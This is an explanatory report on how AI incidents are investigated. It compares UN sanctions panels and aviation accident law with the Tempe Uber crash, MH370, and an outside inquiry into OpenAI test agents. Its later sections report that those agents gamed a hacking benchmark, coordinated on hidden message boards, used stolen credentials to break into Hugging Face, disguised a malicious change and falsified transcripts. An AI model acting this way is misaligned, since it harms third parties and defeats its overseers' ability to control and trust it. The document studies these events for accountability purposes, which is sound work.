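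The disagreement is partly about words. Some specialists call every loitering munition a lethal autonomous weapon, while others reserve the term for systems that use AI to recognise targets. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition from the 1980s, searches for radar signals and dives at their source without human help. The panel called the Kargu-2 a "loitering munition" in its list of violations and a lethal autonomous weapon in paragraph 63. A journalist who read only that paragraph could easily have mistaken the label for a finding about how the drone behaved.

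### The entry in the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database lists the event as *Incident 121*, titled "Autonomous Kargu-2 Drone Allegedly Remotely Used to Hunt down Libyan Soldiers". The title does not explain how the drone could be both autonomous and remotely used. The entry's summary alleges that STM developed an AI system, that the Tripoli government deployed it, and that it "harmed Libyan soldiers".

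The word "alleged" is accurate and useful, but it applies to every claim in the sentence. A reader cannot tell that the supply of the drone is well supported, that its autonomous use is a matter of interpretation, or that the panel never alleged harm from it.

The AI Incident Database entry lists four reports: Kallenborn's article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and pieces by NPR, iAfrikan and The New York Times. All four rely on the same passage of the panel's report, so they count as one source on what happened. The entry does not list the panel's report, and adding it would let readers see the "or" in the original passage.

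All four also date from 2021. Panels update their findings, and the 2021 report has a section for updates to violations it had reported earlier. Any correction to paragraph 63 would belong in one of the panel's later reports, which someone relying on the entry alone would not know to check. These include its *Final report of the Panel of Experts* (2022) and the reports that accompany its *Letter dated 14 September 2023* (2023) and *Letter dated 6 December 2024* (2024).

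### Criticisms of sanctions panels

Panels are often criticized as political. The Council creates them, and its members can end them. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, and that panel disbanded the following month. Demir suggested that the claim about the Kargu-2 was part of an attempt to create a false impression of Turkish drones. Dujardin wondered whether the Libya panel had slanted its account to press states into regulating military AI, but he gave no evidence.

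The Libya panel's record makes simple partisanship unlikely. The panel found that Turkey had armed one side and the United Arab Emirates the other, and that Russia, a permanent member of the Security Council, had provided air defence systems to Russian private military operatives. However, a panel that criticises both sides can still get an individual finding wrong, and careless drafting would explain paragraph 63 without any political motive.

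Anonymous sources are a more serious problem in this case. TurDef stressed that the people behind the allegations were unnamed. The panel has a strong reason to protect them. On 10 November 2020, the lawyer Hanan al-Baraasi was shot dead in a busy street in Benghazi. The day before, in online videos, she had criticised corruption in Haftar's forces and promised to share evidence against his son. Secure UN archives hold the material that could identify the panel's sources, and the panel can give the Council more detail in confidential annexes.

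A panel can protect a source's name and still explain how the source knows something. In a passage about Sudanese fighters, the Libya panel described its confidential sources as having "detailed knowledge of the deployment". For the section that includes the Kargu-2 drone, it cited only "confidential military sources". It could have said whether any of them had operated the drone, watched it attack or heard about it from a colleague, and whether they had learned of it independently of one another.

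Critics also object that nobody cross-examines a panel's witnesses, even though its findings can lead to a freeze on someone's assets without a trial. The panel holds that sanctions are meant to prevent harm rather than punish, but it accepts that merely naming someone can hurt them, so it offers an opportunity to reply. The exchange with Azee Air worked somewhat like a slow, written cross-examination, since each side had to answer the other's technical arguments. But the substitute is limited, because the accused party cannot question a confidential source or see everything the source provided. The panel can also withhold the opportunity to reply for any reason it can justify, and it offered one only in "the majority of incidents".

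Writing to STM before publication would have taken little effort. The panel could have asked which software the drones in Libya ran, whether an operator could turn off the data link, and whether the drone or the tablet kept a record of each flight. STM might have refused to answer or given a misleading reply, but the panel would have had specific statements to check, as it did with the airline.

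## What does accident investigation law give an investigator?

The UN panel on Libya could write to governments and companies but could not make them answer. Air accident investigators can usually enter the crash site, take custody of the wreckage and demand the manufacturer's data. In exchange, the law bars them from addressing who should pay damages or go to prison.

### The international rules

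The rules for investigating aircraft accidents are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains the annex but normally leaves investigations to states. According to ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, investigations aim only to prevent future accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. An accident is an event in which an aircraft's operation kills or seriously injures someone, or the aircraft goes missing or suffers damage that needs repair.

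The country where the accident happened leads the investigation, though it can delegate the work. The countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and manufactured may each appoint a representative, with advisers, to take part. This gives the investigators access to people who know how the aircraft works. A country that lost many citizens may send an expert to visit the scene and see the facts that the lead country releases.

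If the lead country neither investigates nor delegates, the other four can ask to take over. They should go ahead if they get no reply within 30 days, according to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary from IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations.

Each state must have an investigation authority that is independent of its aviation regulator, because the regulator may have approved the part that failed. Desjardin (2020), in *ICAO provisions on the protection of accident/incident investigation records*, lists the records this authority must protect, including cockpit recordings, witness statements, medical information and drafts of the final report. Nobody may use these records for another purpose, such as a prosecution, unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to this and future investigations. Without this protection, pilots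 and engineers might stop speaking openly.

For accidents that attract wide public attention, the lead country should publish the established facts within 30 days. It later sends a draft final report to the other participating countries, which have 30 days to comment, or 60 if they ask for more time. It should append any comments it rejects to the report. The opportunity to reply that the UN panel offered was much weaker, because the panel could withhold it. The final report sets out facts, analysis, conclusions and safety recommendations in separate parts. It should appear within 12 months if possible; otherwise, the lead country must publish a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident.

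### What the NTSB can demand

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air, road, rail and marine accidents. Under *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, its staff may enter property where an accident happened or wreckage lies, and inspect any related record. Only the Board may decide how to test the evidence, who tests it and who watches. It can subpoena witnesses and documents, and if someone refuses to comply, a federal court can order them to do so and punish disobedience as contempt. Anyone who knowingly conceals part of a crashed civil aircraft without authority faces up to ten years in prison.

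Congress has updated these powers for digital evidence. It added electronic records to the inspection power in October 2018. Since May 2024, the Board has also been able to require three things from an operator, a manufacturer or their suppliers and parent companies:

- any recorder or recorded information relevant to the accident;
- whatever the Board needs to read and interpret the recording;
- design and performance data that let the Board run its own physics-based simulations.

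The Board gets much of its technical help through the party system, in which it invites organisations involved in the accident to assist. A party might be the airline, the engine maker or a government agency. Its representatives must sign an NTSB form certifying that they are taking part to help the safety investigation and not to prepare for a lawsuit. Lawyers and people who represent claimants or insurers cannot serve as party representatives. Under the federal rule reproduced by FindLaw, an organisation that breaks these conditions can lose its party status.

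An investigation usually ends with a probable cause, which is the Board's conclusion about why the accident happened. It is not a finding of legal fault. Section 1154(b) of Title 49 bars any part of a Board report from evidence in a civil suit for damages over the accident. Without this rule, companies would have more reason to contest the Board's reports as they would a verdict.

The rule does not keep the underlying facts out of court. eCFR's *Definitions* defines the Board's accident report, which contains the probable cause, separately from the investigators' factual report. Parties also sign a form acknowledging that facts gathered in an investigation may appear in litigation. But in a helicopter case described in Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*, a judge excluded a Board report and parts of an expert's declaration, despite the argument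 that factual information from an investigation is admissible. A claimant is therefore safer relying on the factual report or the original records.

### How the European rules differ

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) covers only civil aviation. States can notify ICAO that they depart from an Annex 13 standard, but EU members cannot opt out of the regulation. It also goes further than Annex 13 in some respects, such as requiring countries to plan help for victims and their relatives.

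In several European countries, prosecutors routinely open a criminal inquiry after a fatal crash, so the regulation sets out how the criminal and safety investigations share evidence and protect its chain of custody. The safety investigator keeps custody of the flight recorders and must be able to trace what happens to them, while the judicial authority can send an official to accompany the recorders. The investigator needs the judicial authority's agreement before running a test that might alter or destroy evidence.

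The European rules on responding to investigators' recommendations cover more recipients than the American ones. In the United States, the Secretary of Transportation must answer the NTSB's recommendations within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. The EU sets a similar 90-day requirement for everyone who receives a recommendation, including manufacturers. Neither system makes the recommendations binding.

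The EU regulation has no general equivalent of section 1154(b), so national courts can decide whether to admit a report. The English Court of Appeal admitted one in *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014), when the regulation still applied in the United Kingdom. It let the family of a man killed in a light aircraft crash use the official investigators' report in a claim against the pilot.

### The crash in Tempe

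On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself while an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB published its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), 20 months after the crash.

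Investigators used Uber's data to reconstruct how the driving system had classified the woman and where it had predicted she would go:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None; the car is travelling at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or moving along the next lane | None |
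| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | System plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | System detects an emergency but holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | System sounds an alarm and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | – | – | Operator turns the wheel; the car is travelling at 39 mph |

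The car slowed before the impact because it was approaching a planned right turn, not because it had reacted to the woman. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the car hit her.

The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Whenever its classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision, not just make it less severe.

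By a rough calculation, a correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would have left the car just enough room to stop. The system could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, but its limits on sudden braking meant it needed 1.4 seconds to reach that level. Stopping from 44 mph would therefore have taken about 42 metres. The car was about 48 metres from the point of impact at 2.5 seconds before the collision. One second later it was about 28 metres away, and the system could no longer have stopped in time within its own limits.

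### The records behind the timeline

Uber's logs are the only record of how the software classified the woman. Volvo's modules separately saved between 8 and 15 seconds of data from around the impact, and investigators found that the two records matched on how the car moved. This is good corroboration for the speeds in Uber's logs, but not for the classifications.

The NTSB had stronger independent evidence about the operator. She told investigators she had put her personal phone in her purse and was using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data showed no interaction for the last 19 minutes. Video from inside the car showed her looking down towards the centre console 23 times in the final three minutes, including for most of the last six seconds. The tablet data and the video came from Uber, which might have preferred to blame an individual. But police also obtained records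 from streaming companies, which showed her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip.

The dashboard video was misleading by itself. The woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. Four days later, police recreated the scene under the same street lighting, and an officer in the car could see a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet away, a distance a car covers in about ten seconds at 44 mph. The officer was driving at only 5 mph and presumably expected to see someone, so the test overstates what a normal driver would notice. But it still shows that the road was much brighter than it looks in the video.

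The investigators also used simulations. Uber's system had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements and calculated that its brakes would have avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber also reported that a later version of its software would have prevented the crash. Both companies had an interest in these results, and Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. The power that Congress added in 2024 would help the Board run such simulations itself.

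### Separating the operator, the design and the company

The NTSB gave separate findings about each person, organisation and system involved, but it did not give them equal weight in its statement of probable cause:

| Subject | Main finding | Place in the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Watched her phone instead of the road | Probable cause |
| Uber's management | Poor risk assessment and supervision, and too little done to keep operators alert | Contributing factor |
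| Driving system | Could not classify the woman correctly or predict her path | Not named separately |
| Pedestrian | Crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs | Contributing factor |
| Arizona's transport department | Too little oversight of testing | Contributing factor |

The evidence against Uber's management was specific. In autumn 2017, the company had gone from two operators in each car to one. It had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in under a year, but rarely checked the cameras unless someone reported a problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

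The probable cause statement doesn't mention the driving system, even though the system tracked the woman for more than five seconds without braking. The Board reasoned that an experimental system will fail, so safety depends on the safeguards around it. This approach is useful for preventing the next crash, but a reader who sees only the probable cause will learn almost nothing about the software. The findings and the timeline are a better guide to what the AI did.

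The Board also recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, require safety assessments from companies testing automated cars. NHTSA replied 86 days after receiving the recommendations, just within the statutory limit (NHTSA, 2020).

### Does the party system favour manufacturers?

Critics argue that the party system lets companies help investigate themselves. The companies' engineers see the evidence early and may be the only people who fully understand the product. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a company whose products or staff were involved could also propose findings and a probable cause to the NTSB. Lawyers for the victims' families have no such role during the investigation. RAND, a US research institute, warned in a 2000 review of the NTSB that the companies most likely to become parties are also likely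 to be defendants in later lawsuits.

The usual reply is that the Board needs this expertise and keeps control of the tests and conclusions. The Tempe investigation offers some support for this. The parties were two Volvo companies, Uber and Arizona's transport department, and the Board still criticised Uber and the department. The parties' interests also conflicted. Volvo had a reason to show that its brakes would have worked, and showing this would make Uber's decision to disable them look worse.

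But the reply is only partly convincing. The Board ranked the operator first in its probable cause, and she was not a party to the investigation. The evidence against her was strong, so this does not prove that the parties influenced the result. Still, as a non-party she had less opportunity than Uber to argue over the ranking. The imbalance could be worse in an AI investigation if the developer were the only party that understood the model. Engineers from a rival company or a university could provide some competition, as Volvo did in Tempe, though the developer would probably object to sharing its secrets with them.

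### When the recorders are missing

Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 disappeared on 8 March 2014 with 239 people on board. Malaysia led the investigation because the aircraft was registered there. According to ATSB's *MH370 operational search reports*, Australia's transport safety investigators assisted under Annex 13 and led the underwater search. When Malaysia published its report in July 2018, nobody had found the main wreckage or the flight recorders.

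The investigators could still establish part of what happened. AVweb's *Latest MH370 Report Remains Inconclusive* reports that flight simulations showed that someone had probably turned the aircraft off its route manually. The investigators found no personal or financial problems that implicated the crew. They also found that air traffic controllers had failed to monitor their radar displays properly, which delayed the search and rescue.

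The MH370 investigators could not establish why the aircraft turned. Kazinform's *Detailed report on MH370 disappearance fails to explain mystery* quotes the lead investigator, Kok Soo Chon, as saying that the team was "unable to determine the real cause". Kok named the missing evidence, including the flight data and cockpit voice recorders. The team had not identified a plausible mechanical failure that would explain the flight path, but it could not rule one out because of the "same lack of evidence", according to its report as quoted in the Malay Mail (2018). It also could not rule out that a third party was involved.

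This is a good model for an AI incident with missing logs. The investigators did not treat the absence of evidence for a mechanical fault as evidence of a hijacking or a pilot's suicide. They also treated whether the turn was manual as a separate question from who made it and why. Press accounts differ on how certain the manual turn was. AVweb calls it likely, but *New report says it's still unknown why Flight MH370 disappeared* (Masri, 2018) quotes Kok as saying without qualification that the aircraft turned back manually.

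The report was useful even though the investigators could not determine the cause. CNN (2018) reported that they called for better ways to track aircraft that leave their planned routes. This recommendation made sense whatever had happened on board, because airlines and rescuers should be able to find a missing aircraft. Similarly, an investigator who cannot explain why an AI agent deleted a company's files could still recommend better logs and backups.

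### Would an investigation board work for AI?

Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, proposed an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents, partly modelled on the NTSB. They also argued that the law should compel companies to design AI systems that record useful data, as flight recorders do. The case for copying the NTSB depends on four premises:

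1. A recorder of some kind has captured what the AI system did.
2. Investigators can compel whoever holds the evidence to provide it.
3. Accidents are discrete events that investigators can examine one at a time.
4. Investigators can separate learning from blame.

Only some AI systems have a recorder. Uber's car had extensive logs because Uber was using them to develop the software. A company that runs a chatbot or an agent on its own servers can keep similar records, but if someone downloads a model and runs it on a private computer, there may be no log. A power to demand recordings, like the one Congress gave the NTSB in 2024, is useless if nobody made any. Recording everything would also affect more people than it does in aviation, because a popular chatbot's logs contain the private conversations of millions, while a cockpit recorder captures a few people at work.

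Congress could give an AI board the power to compel evidence, including from suppliers and parent companies, as the NTSB can. Understanding that evidence would be harder than getting it, because no developer can fully explain what a large model's weights mean the way a manufacturer can explain how to decode a flight recorder. An AI board would therefore need to run its own experiments on the model, as the NTSB can now run physical simulations.

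National borders also make it harder to compel evidence. If a chatbot harms a user in Kenya, the operator might be in Ireland and the developer in the United States. When an aircraft crashes, Annex 13 settles which country leads the investigation and which others may join, but there is no comparable treaty for AI. Annex 13 and the NTSB's aviation powers also mainly cover civil aircraft, so a civilian AI board built on the same lines would probably have no access to the Pentagon's records on Minab.

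The premise that accidents are discrete fits Tempe, where one car hit one person and the critical events took less than six seconds, but it fits many AI harms badly. Software that wrongly rejects thousands of benefit claims may never cause a single event that looks like a crash, and OpenAI's overly flattering model affected many conversations. A board could investigate patterns, as the NTSB already does in some of its work. For example, its 2018 study of 15 fatal pedestrian crashes led to 11 safety recommendations. For AI, the board would also need a threshold for opening a case, because it could not investigate every bad answer.

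Learning and blame are harder to separate than the rules suggest, even in aviation. ICAO audit results from October 2020, cited by Desjardin, put worldwide implementation at about 42% for arrangements that let safety and judicial investigations cooperate while staying separate, and about 49% for laws that stop people using cockpit recordings for purposes other than investigation. The pilots' federation IFALPA complained in *Access to CVR Data for Maintenance Purposes* (2017) that such uses continued even in countries that had fully adopted the protections. US courts can also order the release of cockpit recordings to a party that needs them for a fair trial, although the recordings must stay under seal.

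Arizona prosecutors charged the operator in Tempe with negligent homicide in 2020, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Section 1154(b) could not have prevented the prosecution because it covers only civil suits for damages. Her case also weakens the claim that investigators depend on people speaking freely, because the investigators established what she was doing from electronic records that contradicted her account.

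Complete separation is therefore unnecessary, but an AI board would still need some protection for witnesses. Logs might show that a company skipped a safety test, but only an employee could explain that a manager had cancelled it to meet a deadline. Dixon and Frase want their agency to find root causes and "keep AI actors accountable". Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems manage both. Congress could separate the two aims by leaving fines to a regulator, barring the board's conclusions from damages suits, and letting courts obtain the original logs directly from the company.

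A board with these powers would be most useful after a serious accident involving a robotaxi or an agent on a company's servers, because detailed records are likely to exist. At present, developers often investigate such incidents voluntarily and choose what to publish. The board would be much less useful to people harmed by a model running on a stranger's laptop, unless the stranger had kept a log.

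## What can outsiders establish when the developer holds the evidence?

Most people who investigate AI incidents lack powers like the NTSB's, so they usually need the developer's permission to see its records. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine what had happened: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the terms on which they worked.

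### The break-in

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must use a particular software flaw to retrieve a secret string called a flag. An estimated 30–40% of the tasks can't be solved this way, which the benchmark's developers did not intend. Agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but on 8 July some of them found a way to leave messages in a shared internal system. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet on 10 July, and agents broke into Hugging Face's servers the next day. About 700 took part in the attack before Hugging Face shut out the last of them on 13 July.

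Hugging Face could verify the break-in from its own logs but could not tell who was behind it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI discovered that its own models had carried out the attack at least a week after the first problematic behaviour. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

### What OpenAI agreed to

On 29 July, OpenAI and the investigators settled on seven questions:

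1. Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them internally or only testing them?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents receive?
3. What were the agents' key actions, and in what order?
4. What was the agents' reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did the agents take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did they collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the nature of the benchmark contribute to the misbehaviour?

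OpenAI asked the investigators to examine how the test contributed to the attack. This was a reasonable question, and they concluded that the impossible tasks had driven agents to search widely for ways to cheat. But the agreement excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training, so the investigators could not examine how OpenAI's training contributed to the attack.

OpenAI also set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. It said a model had first gained administrator access to the shared internal system on 26 June, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. In a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, OpenAI described agents using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and said agents had continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July. Neither was part of the investigation, which also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent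 of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry.

The investigators could not use the internal research model that ran about 95% of the agents in the attack. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out a replay. The investigators had something close to grey-box access, and they also saw the agents' written reasoning and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request records but not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

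OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public version, so it paraphrases other passages. The investigators were sometimes unsure what the original passages meant. OpenAI also removed some figures, part of the methodology, and details of how it had trained and used the research model.

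To make redactions less damaging, the report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a similar statement. A company that insists on removing an awkward fact risks losing this endorsement. But the statement covers only conclusions the investigators could reach, and readers have to trust METR's judgement of what was important.

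### How the records grew between visits

The original plan was a single visit of about two days. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, and each visit changed what they could say.

| Visit | Records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 selected transcripts, then about 200 more; the full message board records arrived late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts, with more time to study them | Evidence that most of the relevant activity was missing |
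| 15–16 August | 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had | A nearly complete set of about 1,300 |

OpenAI had assembled the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of an intrusion. Even if it did this in good faith, the investigators could not assume that the selection was complete or typical. After the first visit, they proposed a broader set of records but offered to continue without it if they could describe the gap. OpenAI chose that option because collecting everything would have taken much longer.

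During their second visit, the investigators tested how much of the activity the transcripts covered. They drew 100 random messages from the message board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the authors of only three. OpenAI later found the authors of six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, traced 25% of them, and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

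This result helped the investigators get more records. OpenAI shared its estimate on 12 August and invited them back to examine a larger set. OpenAI selected this set with a simple search for agents that had interacted with the message board. The investigators could understand and assess this method, unlike a list of keywords chosen to find intrusions.

Wijk and colleagues then repeated the test on the larger set. An AI system searched the transcripts for the source of each of another 100 random messages. It found the exact action that had produced 93 of them and linked six more to an agent in the set. The report's detailed breakdown adds up to 101, so it probably counts one message twice. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. They estimated that the transcripts recorded only a little over 90% of the activity, because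 many had gaps or ended early.

A sample of 100 has a fairly wide margin of error. By a standard calculation, 93 out of 100 is compatible with a true share between 86% and 97%, and 99 out of 100 with one between about 95% and almost 100%. "Well over 95%" is therefore a reasonable best estimate, but the true figure could be close to 95%. The improvement from about 30% is far too large to be due to chance.

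The test also cannot detect messages that agents sent elsewhere, because it starts from messages saved on the main board. The investigators found that some agents had shared files through outside services. They believe this was a small part of the communication, but the sample of 100 messages cannot confirm it.

Other investigators could use the same method whenever they have two overlapping records. For example, if a hospital keeps a list of complaints about a medical chatbot, an investigator could pick 100 complaints at random and look for the matching conversations in the logs the developer supplied. If only 30 are there, the investigator knows the logs are incomplete without relying on the developer's word.

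The transcripts also didn't record when the agent took each action, only roughly when each run started and ended. To reconstruct the order of events across hundreds of agents, the investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the current time, such as after asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times in between. They tested this method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting each one from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes, although the worst was about nine hours out. These figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy because the known times tend to cluster together. The estimates were also within a few minutes of the exact times that OpenAI supplied for 20 actions.

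Even the nearly complete set did not explain an important event. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that an AI analysis had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators suspect that some outside process shut them down but do not know what it was. OpenAI's infrastructure logs might have shown the cause.

### Using AI to analyse the evidence

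Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long. Even two million tokens is about 1.5 million English words, or roughly 15 novels, so three people could not have read one such transcript properly in six days. The investigators gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, the only payment METR took. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only parts of them.

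Many of the main findings depend on this work. The estimate that about 700 agents joined the attack comes from one of 12 automated searches through the transcripts. The investigators did not have time during the last visit to absorb much of the analysis from three of the other searches.

Some of the AI analysts' errors were simple. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. Checking ten cases by hand is relatively easy, but finding what a search has missed is much harder. The investigators' first search for deception missed that agents had falsified small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts.

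The AI analysts also described the agents' behaviour too favourably. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, and labelled the change as routine diagnostics. The AI analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked a second AI analyst to review the case, and it wrote that the first may have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because other agents on the message board had approved it.

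GPT-5.6 Sol had a serious conflict of interest as an analyst because it had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have. OpenAI also supplied the evidence and the computing power.

These problems affect some findings much more than others. People can read the messages on the board and check when an agent first posted stolen credentials. But the finding that agents rarely tried to avoid detection by humans depends on the AI analysts having found any attempts and described them fairly. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression, but they were working from the same company's records. A model from another developer could repeat the searches and might make different mistakes, though OpenAI would probably be reluctant to show it confidential transcripts.

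### Hugging Face's logs and OpenAI's report

Hugging Face's logs are the best check on OpenAI's records because another organisation made them. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face's analysis found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. This fits the investigators' timeline, in which agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server early on 11 July and lost access on 13 July. The transcripts also match Hugging Face's account of when it cut off the attackers. But Wijk and colleagues relied on the companies' own timelines for technical details of how far the agents got, so their report does not corroborate those details.

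A victim's logs can show what an attacker did but rarely why. Early accounts, as The Decoder summarised them in July, described an attempt to steal the solutions to the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Both the agents' behaviour and their written reasoning support this conclusion. The agents had worked out how to generate the flags within hours of setting up the board, so they had little need to steal them. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag, so they looked for information about the scorer.

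The Decoder's account also puts the start of the incident on 9 July. The investigators' timeline dates the first unauthorised messages of this run to 8 July and the attack to 11 July. All three dates can be right if they refer to different events.

OpenAI published its own report on 26 August, the same day the investigators published theirs. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and checking its claims was outside their scope. OpenAI's report drew partly on the investigators' work, so any agreement between the two reports is weak corroboration.

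OpenAI has also disclosed problems that the investigators did not examine, including the message boards that agents used in training and compromised credentials on four other platforms. These disclosures are fairly credible because a company has little reason to invent failures of its own. They are much weaker evidence that OpenAI disclosed everything.

### Was the scope too narrow?

METR had recently published its own view of what such an investigation should involve. Readers can use The Decoder's summary of this July framework to compare what METR wanted with what it got.

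| METR's framework | The investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model |
| See complete transcripts, or reconstruct the environment | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90% of activity on the message board |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the scope |
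| Spend weeks or months on a full investigation | Six days on site |

The framework also includes the questions of whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. The investigation covered none of these. The answers would be the most useful ones to someone deciding whether OpenAI's next model is safe. They could also embarrass OpenAI the most, since the company had already admitted that the attack happened.

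METR accepted the limits for two reasons. First, it wanted to publish quickly. Its framework says that a narrower first investigation can give the public basic facts sooner, and this one produced a report within a month. Second, METR depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. In a footnote, the investigators acknowledge that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions.

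The footnote is unusually frank in disclosing that OpenAI commented on four drafts and that the investigators changed emphasis and tone as well as making corrections. The report's language is therefore more likely to have been softened than its counts and dates. Its praise for OpenAI's openness deserves some caution for the same reason, though OpenAI provided far more in August than it had agreed to in July.

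OpenAI could comment on the findings, which was a much better opportunity to reply than the UN panel gave the maker of the Kargu-2. But OpenAI could also control what the public could read about them.

### What came of METR's agreement with Anthropic

METR obtained broader terms for its next investigation. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real systems during security tests. METR could see transcripts from before and after the incidents, and Anthropic employees could share confidential information with it. The agreement ran for eight weeks, but Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary.

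Anthropic discovered the gap in its first search while assembling transcripts for METR's outside review. An outside investigator can therefore improve a company's own search before reading any records.

Eight weeks from the announcement was early November, but METR does not appear to have published a report on the four incidents by early December. The delay isn't evidence of a dispute, since Anthropic had offered more time. However, the public still has only Anthropic's account of most of what happened.

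Anthropic meanwhile widened METR's access, announcing in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic gave up any veto over publication. It can require redactions only in categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. OpenAI had a much broader right to remove any non-public information.

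Even so, giving an evaluator good access does not guarantee that anyone else can check the results. In November, METR published a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent over eleven weeks at the company and held about 15 interviews. But METR said Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The work began in August, so the redaction terms announced in October may not have applied to it.

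When a committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused to provide the unredacted report because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers (White, 2026). In the same letter to the committee's chair, White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Committee members can learn METR's conclusion and its level of confidence, but they cannot examine the evidence themselves.

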